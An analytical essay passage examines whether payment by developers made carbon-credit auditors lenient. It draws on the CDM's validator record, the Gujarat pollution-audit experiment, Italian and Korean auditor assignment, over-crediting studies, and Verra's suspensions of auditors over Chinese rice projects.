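There is little evidence on fees. The Guardian (2010) reported that Nepal's government had paid DNV €150,000 for initial site visits and related services on a household biogas programme, and would owe €50,000 for each annual visit afterwards. At the exchange rates in the article, the annual fee was about 16% of the $400,000 a year that Nepal expected from its credits. DNV said its fees reflected the market rate because of competition. A Nepalese official said demand for validators exceeded supply and a project might wait six months to a year.

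Long queues are hard to reconcile with a price war, because a firm whose customers will wait a year has no need to offer discounts. The CDM Accreditation Panel had even considered capping fees, which would make little sense if the main worry was that audits were too cheap, but it held back because a cap might reduce the supply of audits. Queen wanted validators to raise salaries and prices to keep their staff. All this suggests that audits were scarce and, for small projects, expensive. Still, one programme in Nepal is weak evidence of what it cost to audit a dam in China, and a high fee does not guarantee that anyone spent long on the work.

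Figures on working time are even harder to find, partly because validators did not want to record them. The Board's draft accreditation requirements called for firms to calculate and document the days needed for each component of an audit. Brinks and Lehmann replied that this was impractical, and that DNV estimated a total for a typical project and added days for complex ones. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the firm could tell how long the auditors had spent on additionality.

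Brinks and Lehmann also defended targets for the number of projects validated in a given period. They saw no conflict of interest as long as refusals counted towards the target as well as approvals. Counting both would remove the incentive to approve projects, but the target would still encourage rushed work.

However, part of the validation backlog may reflect validators' reluctance to disappoint clients. Many validations had gone on for several years, and the Board was considering a target of 180 days. Ritchie attributed the delays largely to the time it took to resolve questions that validators had raised with developers, but leaving a doubtful project open for years also lets a validator avoid refusing it. According to Copenhagen Countdown, validators at the Copenhagen meeting discussed clearing the backlog by cancelling contracts or issuing negative opinions, which they could presumably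 have done earlier.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations overlap, but each makes some predictions that the others do not.

| Explanation | Audits should be worst when | Audits should improve if |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | The client has a lot of future work to offer | Someone else hires the validator, with the same staff and rules |
| Weak supervision | The Board is unlikely to check the work | The Board checks more often or punishes more heavily, while developers still pay |
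| Lack of skills and clear rules | The technology is unfamiliar or the rule is new or vague | Staff are better trained or the rules are clearer, with the same payer and the same supervision |

The manual's arrival in November 2008 provides a limited test of the last row. If unclear rules were the main problem, the Board should have found less to correct afterwards. But in the first eight months of 2009, only 136 of the 439 projects it registered (31%) went through automatically, compared with 41% in the first Öko-Institut rating. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the Board was becoming stricter and validators had finished many of these audits before they had the manual.

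The direction of the known mistakes does not show whether validators were biased or confused. A biased validator should err in its client's favour, while a confused one should also refuse some good projects, but the Board ruled only on projects that validators had approved, so its statistics contain no wrongful refusals. The bad inputs in approved projects tended to favour the developer, but that does not prove bias either. The developer wrote the spreadsheet and had every reason to shade the figures in its own favour, so even an honest validator that missed errors at random would let through mostly errors that helped its client.

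A better test would compare a validator's work for repeat and one-off clients, since both have reason to skew their figures. If the validator missed about as many bad inputs for each, lack of skill would be the more likely cause. If it missed many more for repeat clients, flaws in the manual would not easily explain the difference.

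## Whether auditors report differently when someone else hires them

If payment by clients makes auditors lenient, the same auditors should become stricter once somebody else hires them. The CDM never tried this, although its Accreditation Panel considered it in 2009. The best test comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a package of reforms there cut false reports by about 80%. The package changed who chose and paid the auditors, but it also added repeat measurements by a second team, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing who hired them.

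### The option the Panel rejected

In December 2008 the treaty's member governments asked the Board to look for ways to make validators more impartial, and the Board passed the question to the CDM Accreditation Panel. In its September 2009 report, the Panel accepted that having the Board hire validators would remove the temptation to please developers, but rejected the idea because of six difficulties.

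The Panel gave each difficulty only a few lines and estimated no costs. It also did not discuss assigning validators by lot and paying them from a common fund financed by developers, which would address several of its objections.

| Difficulty | The Panel's concern | Would a lottery and a common fund solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Validators could not predict their workload, and the Board might hire a firm without enough staff. | Mostly, if validators declared how many projects they could take in each sector |
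| Hidden conflicts | The Board might unknowingly hire a firm that had other business with the developer. | Partly, since a developer would seldom draw its own consultant |
| Liability | It was unclear who would be liable if a validator's incompetence led to a review or rejection. | No |
| Disputes | Many might object to how the Board allocated projects. | Mostly, since nobody would be choosing |
| Logistics | A fair and transparent system would take a lot of work. | Partly, since a computer can do the draw |
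| Payment | It was unclear how the Board would pay validators. | Partly, since somebody would still have to set the fees |

The concern about hidden conflicts is weak because the Panel also proposed banning validators from auditing clients for which they had done other work. To enforce that ban, the Board would have needed the same information that the Panel thought it would lack.

South Korea and Italy have since assigned auditors on a larger scale than the CDM would have needed for its 660 requests for registration in 2009. South Korea's financial regulator assigned auditors to 1,859 companies in 2024 (Asia Business Daily, *1,859 Companies Designated for Auditors Last Year... Up 11.5% from Previous Year*, 2025). Italy draws auditors for thousands of municipalities by computer. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that about 20% of the auditors drawn first refuse the job,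 but fewer than 3% of municipalities have needed a new draw.

Liability is a more serious problem. If the Board had forced developers to use DNV in 2008 instead of letting them choose, they would have had a much better case for blaming the Board when DNV's suspension delayed their credits. The Board could have made validators liable in their contracts, but it had not even agreed on a procedure for excess credits.

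The Board already collected fees from projects and could have collected the cost of audits in the same way. Setting the audit fees would have been harder, because a dam and a household biogas programme need different amounts of work, and a fee that was too low would have encouraged rushed audits.

Governments would have had to amend the founding rules, but the Panel was willing to consider that. It had also raised the idea of the Board hiring a validator to finish a suspended firm's work, so it evidently thought the difficulties could be overcome on a small scale.

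A year later, Lund proposed that the Board select and pay validators, essentially the option the Panel had rejected. If the Board chose validators freely, it could reward strict ones with more work, which a simple lottery cannot do. But it would also face the disputes over allocation that the Panel feared, and validators might start giving the Board the opinions it seemed to want. A lottery that gave validators with better records more tickets would be a reasonable compromise.

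### How the Gujarat experiment worked

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state pollution regulator. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

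The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, some auditors were probably inventing readings without taking samples.

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, they randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. The number of factories each audit firm received depended on how many certified teams it had. A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.

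Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the original visit. The auditors knew that these back-checks were possible, but in the first year nobody specified a penalty for doing badly on them.

In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

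error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

and combined the results into one score that gave air and water equal weight. The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on the same scale. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic water pollution, it was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water got no further treatment. If an auditor reported 28 and the back-check found 130, the error would be about −0.5.

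The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

The money for the central pool was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether a regulator could collect it from the factories, which was one of the Panel's worries.

### False reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit for suspended particulate matter (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% of the factories were above it.

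Most of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were also suspiciously close to the limit. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to pick a number just below the limit, since a very low one might attract attention.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
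| Particulate readings that back-checks put at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, as the second and third rows show. Around 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the types of factory that failed to file, the estimated reduction in false reports fell from 23 percentage points to 19.

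Factories in the reformed system also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator ordered closures or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were less than 1.5 times the limit.

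The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300.

### Which part of the package mattered

The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays auditors but factories still choose them, a factory can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, a factory can offer its auditor a bribe.

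In the model of the validator's choice, random assignment removes most of what a validator loses by refusing a client, while back-checks increase its expected loss from a bad approval. The experiment introduced both changes at the same time, and either alone might have been enough to make auditors more honest.

The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed system fell during the first year, but when the bonus began, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Something else may have changed that season, but the bonus is the most likely explanation.

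Back-checks also seem to have helped when factories still chose and paid their auditors. Under that old system, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at other factories. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

No similar evidence isolates the effect of central payment or random assignment. Auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution starting in the first season, before there was any bonus or stated penalty. They no longer needed to please the factory, which may explain much of the increase, but they may also have feared that bad results on back-checks would lose them future work.

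Higher fees alone probably did little. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the reformed system raised the fee by only 21,000 rupees. An auditor who cared only about money and did not fear a penalty would usually have taken the higher fee and continued to invent readings.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that auditors' skills do not explain the difference in their reports. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Over the two years, firms that worked under both reported readings as within the limits 18 percentage points less often at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. A firm's staff were presumably no better at taking samples at one factory than at another. However, the comparison with back-checks is less precise when restricted to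 these firms, and its result could be due to chance.

### Italy's random draws

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, but Italy had adopted a partial exception in 2011, during the European debt crisis. Until then, mayors in effect chose the accountants who audited their municipalities' budgets. From December 2012, municipalities in most of the country had to appoint an auditor drawn at random from a public list when their current auditor's three-year term ended.

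The Italian reform changed who chose the auditors but left payment almost untouched, since the municipality still set their pay within narrow national limits. This makes the reform useful for separating the effect of who chooses auditors from the effect of how they are paid.

Vannutelli used data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015 to compare those that switched early to randomly drawn auditors with those that switched later. Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term, and 31% lived in the municipality they audited. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

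However, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and signs of financial distress became more common. They concluded that the new auditors made municipalities report their finances more truthfully. They supported this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each first digit appears in unmanipulated figures. The accounts moved closer to the prediction after the reform, but only in central and southern Italy.

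The two studies defined the surplus differently and used different comparison groups. Barone and colleagues included regions exempt from the reform, while Vannutelli excluded them because they set their own fiscal rules, which makes Vannutelli's comparison seem safer. One study treats a higher surplus as a sign of stricter auditors and the other treats a lower surplus as a sign of more honest ones, so surpluses alone are poor evidence of audit quality.

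Before the reform, a mayor could reappoint an auditor only once, so an auditor in a second term had less reason to please the mayor. If the hope of reappointment made auditors lenient, the reform should have had more effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term. Vannutelli found this pattern, though the evidence is only suggestive. Nobody made a similar comparison between CDM validators' repeat and one-off clients.

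Personal ties seem to have mattered too, because the improvement came mainly from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. An auditor may be lenient with a mayor who is a neighbour, whether or not the auditor hopes to be hired again.

### When the factory pays for its own inspection

Inspections of factories that supply foreign brands are close to the opposite case, because the payer varies but the brand mostly keeps control of the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions by one auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The brands usually decided which factories to inspect and whether the brand or the factory would pay.

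Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. The analysis compared each factory with itself at different times, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the gap. The brands did not assign payment at random, but interviews suggested that a factory's record of violations did not influence who paid.

This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One reason may be that the auditing company still depended on the brand for future work, even when a factory paid for an inspection. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But these inspectors also checked different things from the auditors in Gujarat, and no second team repeated their inspections, so nobody knows how many violations they missed under either arrangement.

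The same data support the argument about skills. Each additional training course taken by a team's most highly trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. Four or five extra courses would therefore make about as much difference as changing who paid. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

These results fit a broader pattern described in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, in which Short and Toffel reviewed many studies and found that auditors tend to be more lenient with long-standing clients and those to whom they could sell other services. Credit ratings provide a closer test of the payment argument. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed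 more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

### Auditors chosen by the regulator in South Korea

South Korea has a longer record of regulators choosing auditors for private companies. Under a rule introduced in 2019, a company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the regulator then appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim found that the rule was associated with better financial reporting, which they measured mainly by how much companies artificially smoothed their profits from year to year.

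An earlier study, *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that companies with auditors chosen by the regulator made fewer discretionary adjustments, which managers can use to inflate profits, than companies that had changed auditors voluntarily. This gives some reason to doubt companies' argument that any new auditor would have the same effect because it has no reason to defend the previous auditor's work.

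But the regulator does not choose companies at random, and the results are mixed. One analysis found no sign of better audits among companies assigned an auditor because they failed certain financial criteria, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* reports that, in a survey of 156 companies with newly assigned auditors, the main complaints were excessive fees and the intensity of the audits. The complaint about intensity may be a good sign, since the rule was meant to make audits stricter. The complaint about fees is more relevant to the CDM. A company that cannot choose its auditor has little power to bargain, which is why Gujarat's experiment fixed the price in advance.

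### Pollution readings and judgements about additionality

The Gujarat experiment could measure false reporting because a second team could take another reading at the same pipe. Pollution varies from day to day, but the differences should roughly cancel out over many factories. Additionality can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without credits.

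A second validator could review the same project, but if the two disagreed, the Board would not know which was right. Accuracy bonuses based on agreement with a second opinion would then be risky, because each validator would have a reason to predict what the other would say, and both might settle on the conventional answer. Lawfare cites a related warning from the law professor Lesley McAllister that third-party findings are more likely to be unreliable and inconsistent when there are no objective standards.

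Some parts of a validation could still have been back-checked. For the hydro plant whose developer assumed 22% lower electricity sales, a second team could have asked for the same documents as the validator and, a few years later, compared the sales forecast with the meter readings. High sales in one wet year would prove little, but if a validator's projects regularly sold far more power than forecast in their investment analyses, the Board would have had good reason to suspect the validator. Verification was even more similar to the Gujarat audits, because much of it consisted of checking meters and records.

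Italian budget audits are a better comparison for the parts of validation that require judgement. Vannutelli points out that municipal auditors have more discretion than Gujarat's pollution auditors and that their reports are harder to back-check. Random selection still appeared to make them stricter. Vannutelli also found that the improvement was larger when the auditors had more expertise, so independence may help less if it means replacing someone who knows the subject with someone who does not. A CDM lottery would have had to assign hydropower projects only to validators that understood hydropower, and before 2009 some sectors had very few accredited firms.

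The Gujarat result may also not fully apply to validators because their errors may have been sincere. Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false, but a validator that accepted a doubtful sales forecast may have believed it, perhaps because it is easier to believe a client. Random assignment should reduce this bias too, but back-checks and the threat of being struck off may do less to correct errors that auditors do not know they are making.

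The Board could have tested whether validators report differently when developers choose them. Suppose that validators normally turned down 10% of projects. If the Board had randomly assigned validators to 300 new projects and let developers choose them for another 300, with the same supervision for both groups, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals to 18%. Because a higher refusal rate would not have shown that the extra refusals were correct, the Board could also have asked experts to review a sample of the projects without telling them who had hired the validator.

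## Whether the credits were sound and later markets did better

Lenient audits harm the climate only if they let through projects that do not cut emissions. Studies suggest that the CDM approved many such projects, and quite possibly most CDM credits did not represent real cuts. The validators' share of the blame is less clear, because the CDM's rules would have admitted many of these projects even after a careful audit. Developers still hire and pay the auditors in most newer carbon markets, and the largest voluntary scheme has suspended four auditors for missing serious errors.

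### Indian wind farms

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested whether wind farms in India needed credits by comparing farms in the CDM with farms built without credits. Their data covered 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were in the CDM. For each of the 476, they looked for a farm without credits that was built in the same state and year but was smaller, had less wind and was further from a grid connection. They reasoned that if somebody had built the worse farm without credits, the better one did not need them.

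A 91.8-megawatt CDM wind farm was completed at Jangi in Gujarat in 2011. The same year, a 7.5-megawatt farm opened without credits at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site offered about 5% less power per megawatt of capacity and was three miles further from the nearest substation.

Calel and colleagues found a worse farm built without credits for 257 of the 476 CDM farms, or 54%. Those 257 farms accounted for about 27 million credits, 52% of the total approved for Indian wind power. The true share of farms that did not need credits is probably higher, because the study assumed that a CDM farm needed them if there was no worse farm to compare it with. The CDM would almost certainly have wasted fewer credits if it had chosen its Indian wind farms at random.

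The table shows how the result changes under some of the stricter comparisons that Calel and colleagues tried.

| Comparison | CDM farms that clearly did not need credits | Their credits (millions) | Chance that a lottery would have wasted fewer credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 54% | 27.0 | over 99% |
| The worse farm must have turbines from the same manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 | 59% |
| The worse farm must be in the same village | 13% | 4.2 | 70% |
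| The two farms must have the same capacity, within 1% | 10% | 2.5 | 98% |
| There must be at least two worse farms | 31% | 14.4 | 80% |
| Without credits, the developer would have built a smaller farm | 54% | 8.3 | 28% |

The share falls sharply in most rows, partly because few villages have wind farms both with and without credits. But it falls furthest when the two farms must be the same size, so the main result depends heavily on the assumption that bigger wind farms are more profitable. That assumption is reasonable for wind power, but a developer without credits might have been able to finance only part of a large farm. The last row allows for this.

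The other CDM wind farms could in principle have made up for the waste by helping to establish the industry in India, but each of their credits would have had to represent a cut of 2.12 tonnes of emissions instead of one. This would mean the farms had led to the building of half of India's wind power outside the CDM, which seems unlikely.

Calel and colleagues also extend their result to the whole CDM and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. This figure is much less certain, since results from wind farms in one country are a poor guide to landfills and chemical plants in others.

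### The study for the European Commission

*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, examined the CDM's rules and how developers had applied them. It then rated each type of project on how likely its credits were to be additional and not overstated.

| Type of project | Projects | Possible credits, 2013–2020 (millions) | Likelihood that the credits were sound |
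|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 2,362 | 1,397 | Low |
| Hydropower | 2,010 | 1,669 | Low |
| Waste heat, fuel switching, efficient lighting and cookstoves | 454 | 460 | Low |
| Biomass power, landfill gas and coal mine methane | 709 | 495 | Medium |
| Adipic acid plants and older projects to destroy the gas HFC-23 | 9 | 448 | Medium |
| Nitric acid plants and newer HFC-23 projects | 111 | 359 | High |

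Project types with a low rating made up 85% of the projects and 73% of the possible credits, while those with a high rating made up only 2% of the projects and 7% of the credits.

Some of the wind farms and dams must have needed the credits, so the 85% of CDM projects that Cames and colleagues rated low were not all worthless. That share depends mostly on the ratings of wind and hydropower, which together made up 77% of the projects. If Cames and colleagues had rated those two types as medium, the share of projects with a low rating would have dropped to 8%.

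Cames and colleagues had good reason for the low ratings, because credits brought in little money compared with the cost of a wind farm or a dam. In the hydro plant example, the disputed sales forecast changed the return about three times as much as the credits did. A validator would have needed to be very sure of the forecast to tell whether the credits made any difference. Cames and colleagues therefore recommended dropping the investment analysis for project types like these.

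They also concluded that the scheme as a whole had not improved since earlier assessments, although the Board had improved some of its rules. In 2007, about two thirds of credits came from projects that had no other income, such as those that destroy industrial gases. Such projects are usually additional, because nobody would pay for the equipment without credits. They accounted for less than a quarter of the possible credits for 2013 to 2020. The Board checked individual projects more closely from 2007 onwards, but it did not exclude the types of project that were least likely to need credits.

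The International Emissions Trading Association, an industry group, disagreed, writing to Cames and Harthan that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved (IETA 2017). The study is also not fully independent of the earlier criticism of validators, because it came from the Öko-Institut, which had published the validator ratings, and Lambert Schneider reviewed it.

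The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2017) warned that the doubtful credits could raise emissions by over 3.5 billion tonnes if buyers used them all. Buyers probably did not use them all, because demand for CDM credits had already collapsed.

### A newer estimate

The most recent large estimate also covers projects outside the CDM. In 2024 Benedict Probst of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition and his colleagues published a review in *Nature Communications* of 2,346 carbon projects around the world. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), these projects had received credits for nearly a billion tonnes, a fifth of all carbon credits ever issued. The researchers estimated that more than 84% of those credits did not reflect real emissions cuts.

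Probst told Mongabay, "Even if you fix the audits, you still often have flawed methodologies."

### Why bad credits do not prove bad audits

These studies test the credits and do not show why a validator erred, or even whether it broke any rule. A validator had approved every CDM project that received credits, but a validator could apply the investment test correctly and still approve a project that did not need them.

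Calel and colleagues blame several institutions, starting with the Indian government. Its CDM authority favoured projects that did the most for India's development. Large wind farms in windy places do well on that measure but need credits least. According to a 2008 US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published, Rajesh Kumar Sethi publicly admitted that the authority took the developer "at his word" on additionality. Sethi held a senior post at the authority while he chaired the Board.

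Validators reviewed the applications next, and Calel and colleagues write that they approved practically every one that had a host government's support. That is hard to reconcile with the 437 applications that validators terminated or rejected, unless most of those lacked government approval. The same cable describes a validator urging companies to think of "innovative" ways to qualify, which is a little direct evidence for the payment argument. This is a second-hand account of one remark, but the validator sounds like the facilitator Schneider described.

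The Board approved over 95% of the requests it received. In the last year of the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, it had to decide on nearly 15 projects every working day.

The screening as a whole may have favored projects that didn't need credits. Calel and colleagues found 124 Indian wind farms that applied to the CDM unsuccessfully but went ahead anyway. Of these, 43% would have counted as clearly not needing credits, compared with 54% of the farms the CDM accepted.

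### Ninety-five projects registered with Verra

If payment by developers weakened the CDM's audits, similar failures should appear in other markets where developers pay their auditors, such as the voluntary carbon market. The largest registry in that market is Verra, a non-profit in Washington that runs the Verified Carbon Standard, formerly the Voluntary Carbon Standard. Developers choose and pay an auditor from Verra's approved list. Verra also earns more when projects claim more credits, because its fees rise with the number of credits.

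In 2025 Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published a report on these auditors and an editorial in *Science*. They looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects that Verra or peer-reviewed research had identified as seriously over-credited. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or distributed cookstoves.

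The 95 projects had undergone 305 audits, and 21 of Verra's 33 auditors had carried out at least one, according to the authors' replies to their critics, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) specifies that the 33 were the auditors still active in December 2024. One of the most notorious cases was Kariba, a forest project that received as many as 30 times the credits it deserved. Four auditors had approved it, and all four were still in business, Giles said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*.

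Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had picked, out of 2,485 projects, 95 that they knew were over-credited, and had worked backwards from their conclusion. It added that four auditors had done most of the faulty validations. It also blamed other causes, such as alleged fraud by the former head of a cookstove company and outdated methods for forest projects.

Giles and Coglianese replied that they had never presented the 95 projects as typical. They wanted to know whether the known scandals involved a few bad auditors or many auditors. Their argument also did not depend on why a project had claimed too much, because auditors had approved the credits in every case.

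Their reply convincingly shows that the known failures were spread widely among auditors. But a sample of known failures cannot show how often auditors fail, because it leaves out all the audits of other projects. An auditor with a 1% chance of getting each audit wrong would have a 63% chance of at least one bad audit in 100. Being among the 21 is therefore weak evidence against any particular firm.

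Verra's figures do not provide a failure rate either. The 95 projects are just under 4% of its registered projects, but this counts only over-crediting already found, in three kinds of project. If over-crediting is nearly as common as Probst and his colleagues estimate, the true share is many times higher. If four auditors did most of the faulty validations, they may have been unusually careless or may have done most of the validations overall. The CDM's three largest firms would likewise have accounted for most of its bad validations even if they were no worse than the rest.

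The wide spread also does not show that payment by developers was the cause. All of these auditors worked for developers, so there was again no comparison group, and they all applied the same methods. The auditors' trade association argues that its members only check whether a project follows the registry's method, and that the registry is responsible for whether the credits are sound. If a method lets a developer exaggerate how much forest would have been lost without the project, every auditor that follows the method will approve too many credits.

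However, auditors who follow a method still have many opportunities to be biased. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements by the auditors in one audit. She and Coglianese think much of the bias is unconscious, and they cite laboratory experiments in which auditors favoured a client they knew was imaginary. In one study, having to explain their reasoning to a panel made auditors side with the client even more. If carbon auditors respond the same way, the better documentation that the CDM Board asked for may not make their opinions more independent.

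### Verra's answer to random assignment

Verra defended the payment arrangement by pointing out that the party seeking certification usually pays for it in other industries too, and asked who else would pay.

At least one registry, a smaller one called Isometric, selects and pays the auditors itself and gets its own income from the buyers of credits, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. Buyers who care about their reputation have some reason to want strict audits, but those who mainly want cheap credits do not. Giles saw Isometric more as an admission from inside the industry that the conflict of interest is real than as a solution to it.

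In 2024 the ratings firm Renoster proposed that Verra draw auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and give them a bonus for finding excess credits. Duflo and colleagues tested a similar scheme in Gujarat. Mongabay reports that Verra called random assignment "complicated" and said that an auditor from outside the region could double the cost of an audit. The CDM's Accreditation Panel had raised similar practical objections in 2009. A registry could reduce the extra cost by drawing only from auditors that work in the region, though some places might have very few of them.

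### The Chinese rice projects

Verra prefers to supervise auditors more closely, and in 2024 it introduced a scorecard for their performance. Its toughest action so far concerned 37 projects in China that claimed credits for managing water in rice fields to reduce their methane emissions. All 37 used a CDM calculation method, which Verra had withdrawn in March 2023.

Verra rejected all of the Chinese rice methane projects on 28 August 2024, according to Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Verra rejects China rice methane projects, sanctions companies* (2024). By then, 25 of the projects had received 4.56 million credits in total. Verra found that developers had not properly demonstrated additionality, had overstated the area of their projects and had wrongly classified them as small. The developers also lacked evidence for the baseline and for what they had done in the fields.

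An auditor can use a map or satellite image to check whether a rice field exists and whether its claimed area is right. This does not require clearer rules, whereas judging a disputed wind tariff may. The rice projects are therefore better evidence of poor audits than most of the over-crediting in the studies of CDM projects, though they do not show whether the auditors were biased, rushed or incompetent.

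Verra gave the four auditors involved 15 days to propose corrections. According to Verra's *Suspension of VVBs involved in rice cultivation projects in China*, the firms had to explain why they had missed the problems and how they would avoid doing so again, and their answers were inadequate. On 25 March 2025, Verra (2025) suspended all four from auditing agriculture, forestry and other land-use projects. They were the China Classification Society Certification Company, the China Quality Certification Center, CTI Certification and the German firm TÜV Nord, which was suspended only in China.

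The Öko-Institut rated TÜV Nord highest among CDM validators in 2010. That rating may be a poor guide to its audits of other kinds of projects, and the firm may have changed over the following 15 years.

In some ways Verra was stricter than the CDM Board. The Board had let DNV and SGS finish their pending requests, but Verra refused all pending requests that relied on the suspended firms' land-use audits. Developers had to hire another auditor and start the audit again, although Verra waived its own fee for a second review. After complaints, Verra agreed later in 2025 to consider some of these requests. One condition was that the audit team's leader had not worked on any of the rejected rice projects.

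Verra's suspensions have also lasted much longer than the CDM's. The CDM's Board reinstated each of its three largest validators within about four months, but Verra's *Validation and verification* still listed all four suspensions in October 2026, a year and a half after the decision. Verra sought compensation for the excess credits from the developers. The CDM's founding rules made the auditor liable instead, but the Board never enforced this.

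Verra attributes the rejections to its own quality control and new monitoring programme. But Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025) reports that a whistleblower had raised concerns about the projects. Outside complaints (Green's "fire alarm") seem to have worked at least as well as Verra's own monitoring (the "police patrol").

In December 2025, again after a complaint, Verra (2025) rejected four other Chinese land-use projects because the auditors could not confirm that the projects' government permits were genuine. The projects had received 4.42 million credits. REDD-Monitor reports in *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China* that CTI and TÜV Nord had audited them. Verra also put 35 more projects on hold and opened a separate review of ten that had already left its registry.

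Verra told the projects' original auditors to check whether the permits existed. For the ten withdrawn projects, those auditors were firms Verra had already suspended, so it was relying on them to find their own mistakes. Checking a permit with a government office requires less judgement than an audit, but using a second firm would have been safer.

Verra cleared eight of the 35 projects in April 2026 and was still examining the other 27, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra reinstates eight Chinese carbon projects to registry, probes ongoing into others* (2026). It had reinstated at least four more by 11 June (Verra, 2026).

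### The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism

The CDM's successor is the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which a UN Supervisory Body runs. It kept the CDM's audit arrangement, in which developers hire and pay an accredited firm. Drilled reported in 2025 that the first firm accredited was Carbon Check, an Indian company that also audits projects for Verra.

The mechanism's accreditation standard requires auditors to analyse threats to their own impartiality. Drilled's list of these threats includes developing or financing carbon projects and providing consultancy, training or advertising for them. Like the CDM Accreditation Panel's proposals in 2009, the list covers an auditor's other business but not the fact that the developer pays for the audit itself.

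When Drilled asked about this omission, the Supervisory Body replied that it assesses firms rigorously before accrediting them and then monitors them regularly. Giles was not satisfied, saying that an auditor that rejected 80% of a project's credits would never find another client and that no impartiality procedure could change that. Her claim is probably too strong, since some CDM validators did turn projects down and stayed in business. But if the higher estimates of over-crediting are right, auditors would have to reject most of the credits their clients ask for, which is much harder than rejecting an occasional project.

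The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism had only one accredited auditor in 2025, so there was no record yet by which to judge its supervision. In 2007, before it had suspended anyone, the CDM Board could have given assurances similar to the Supervisory Body's.

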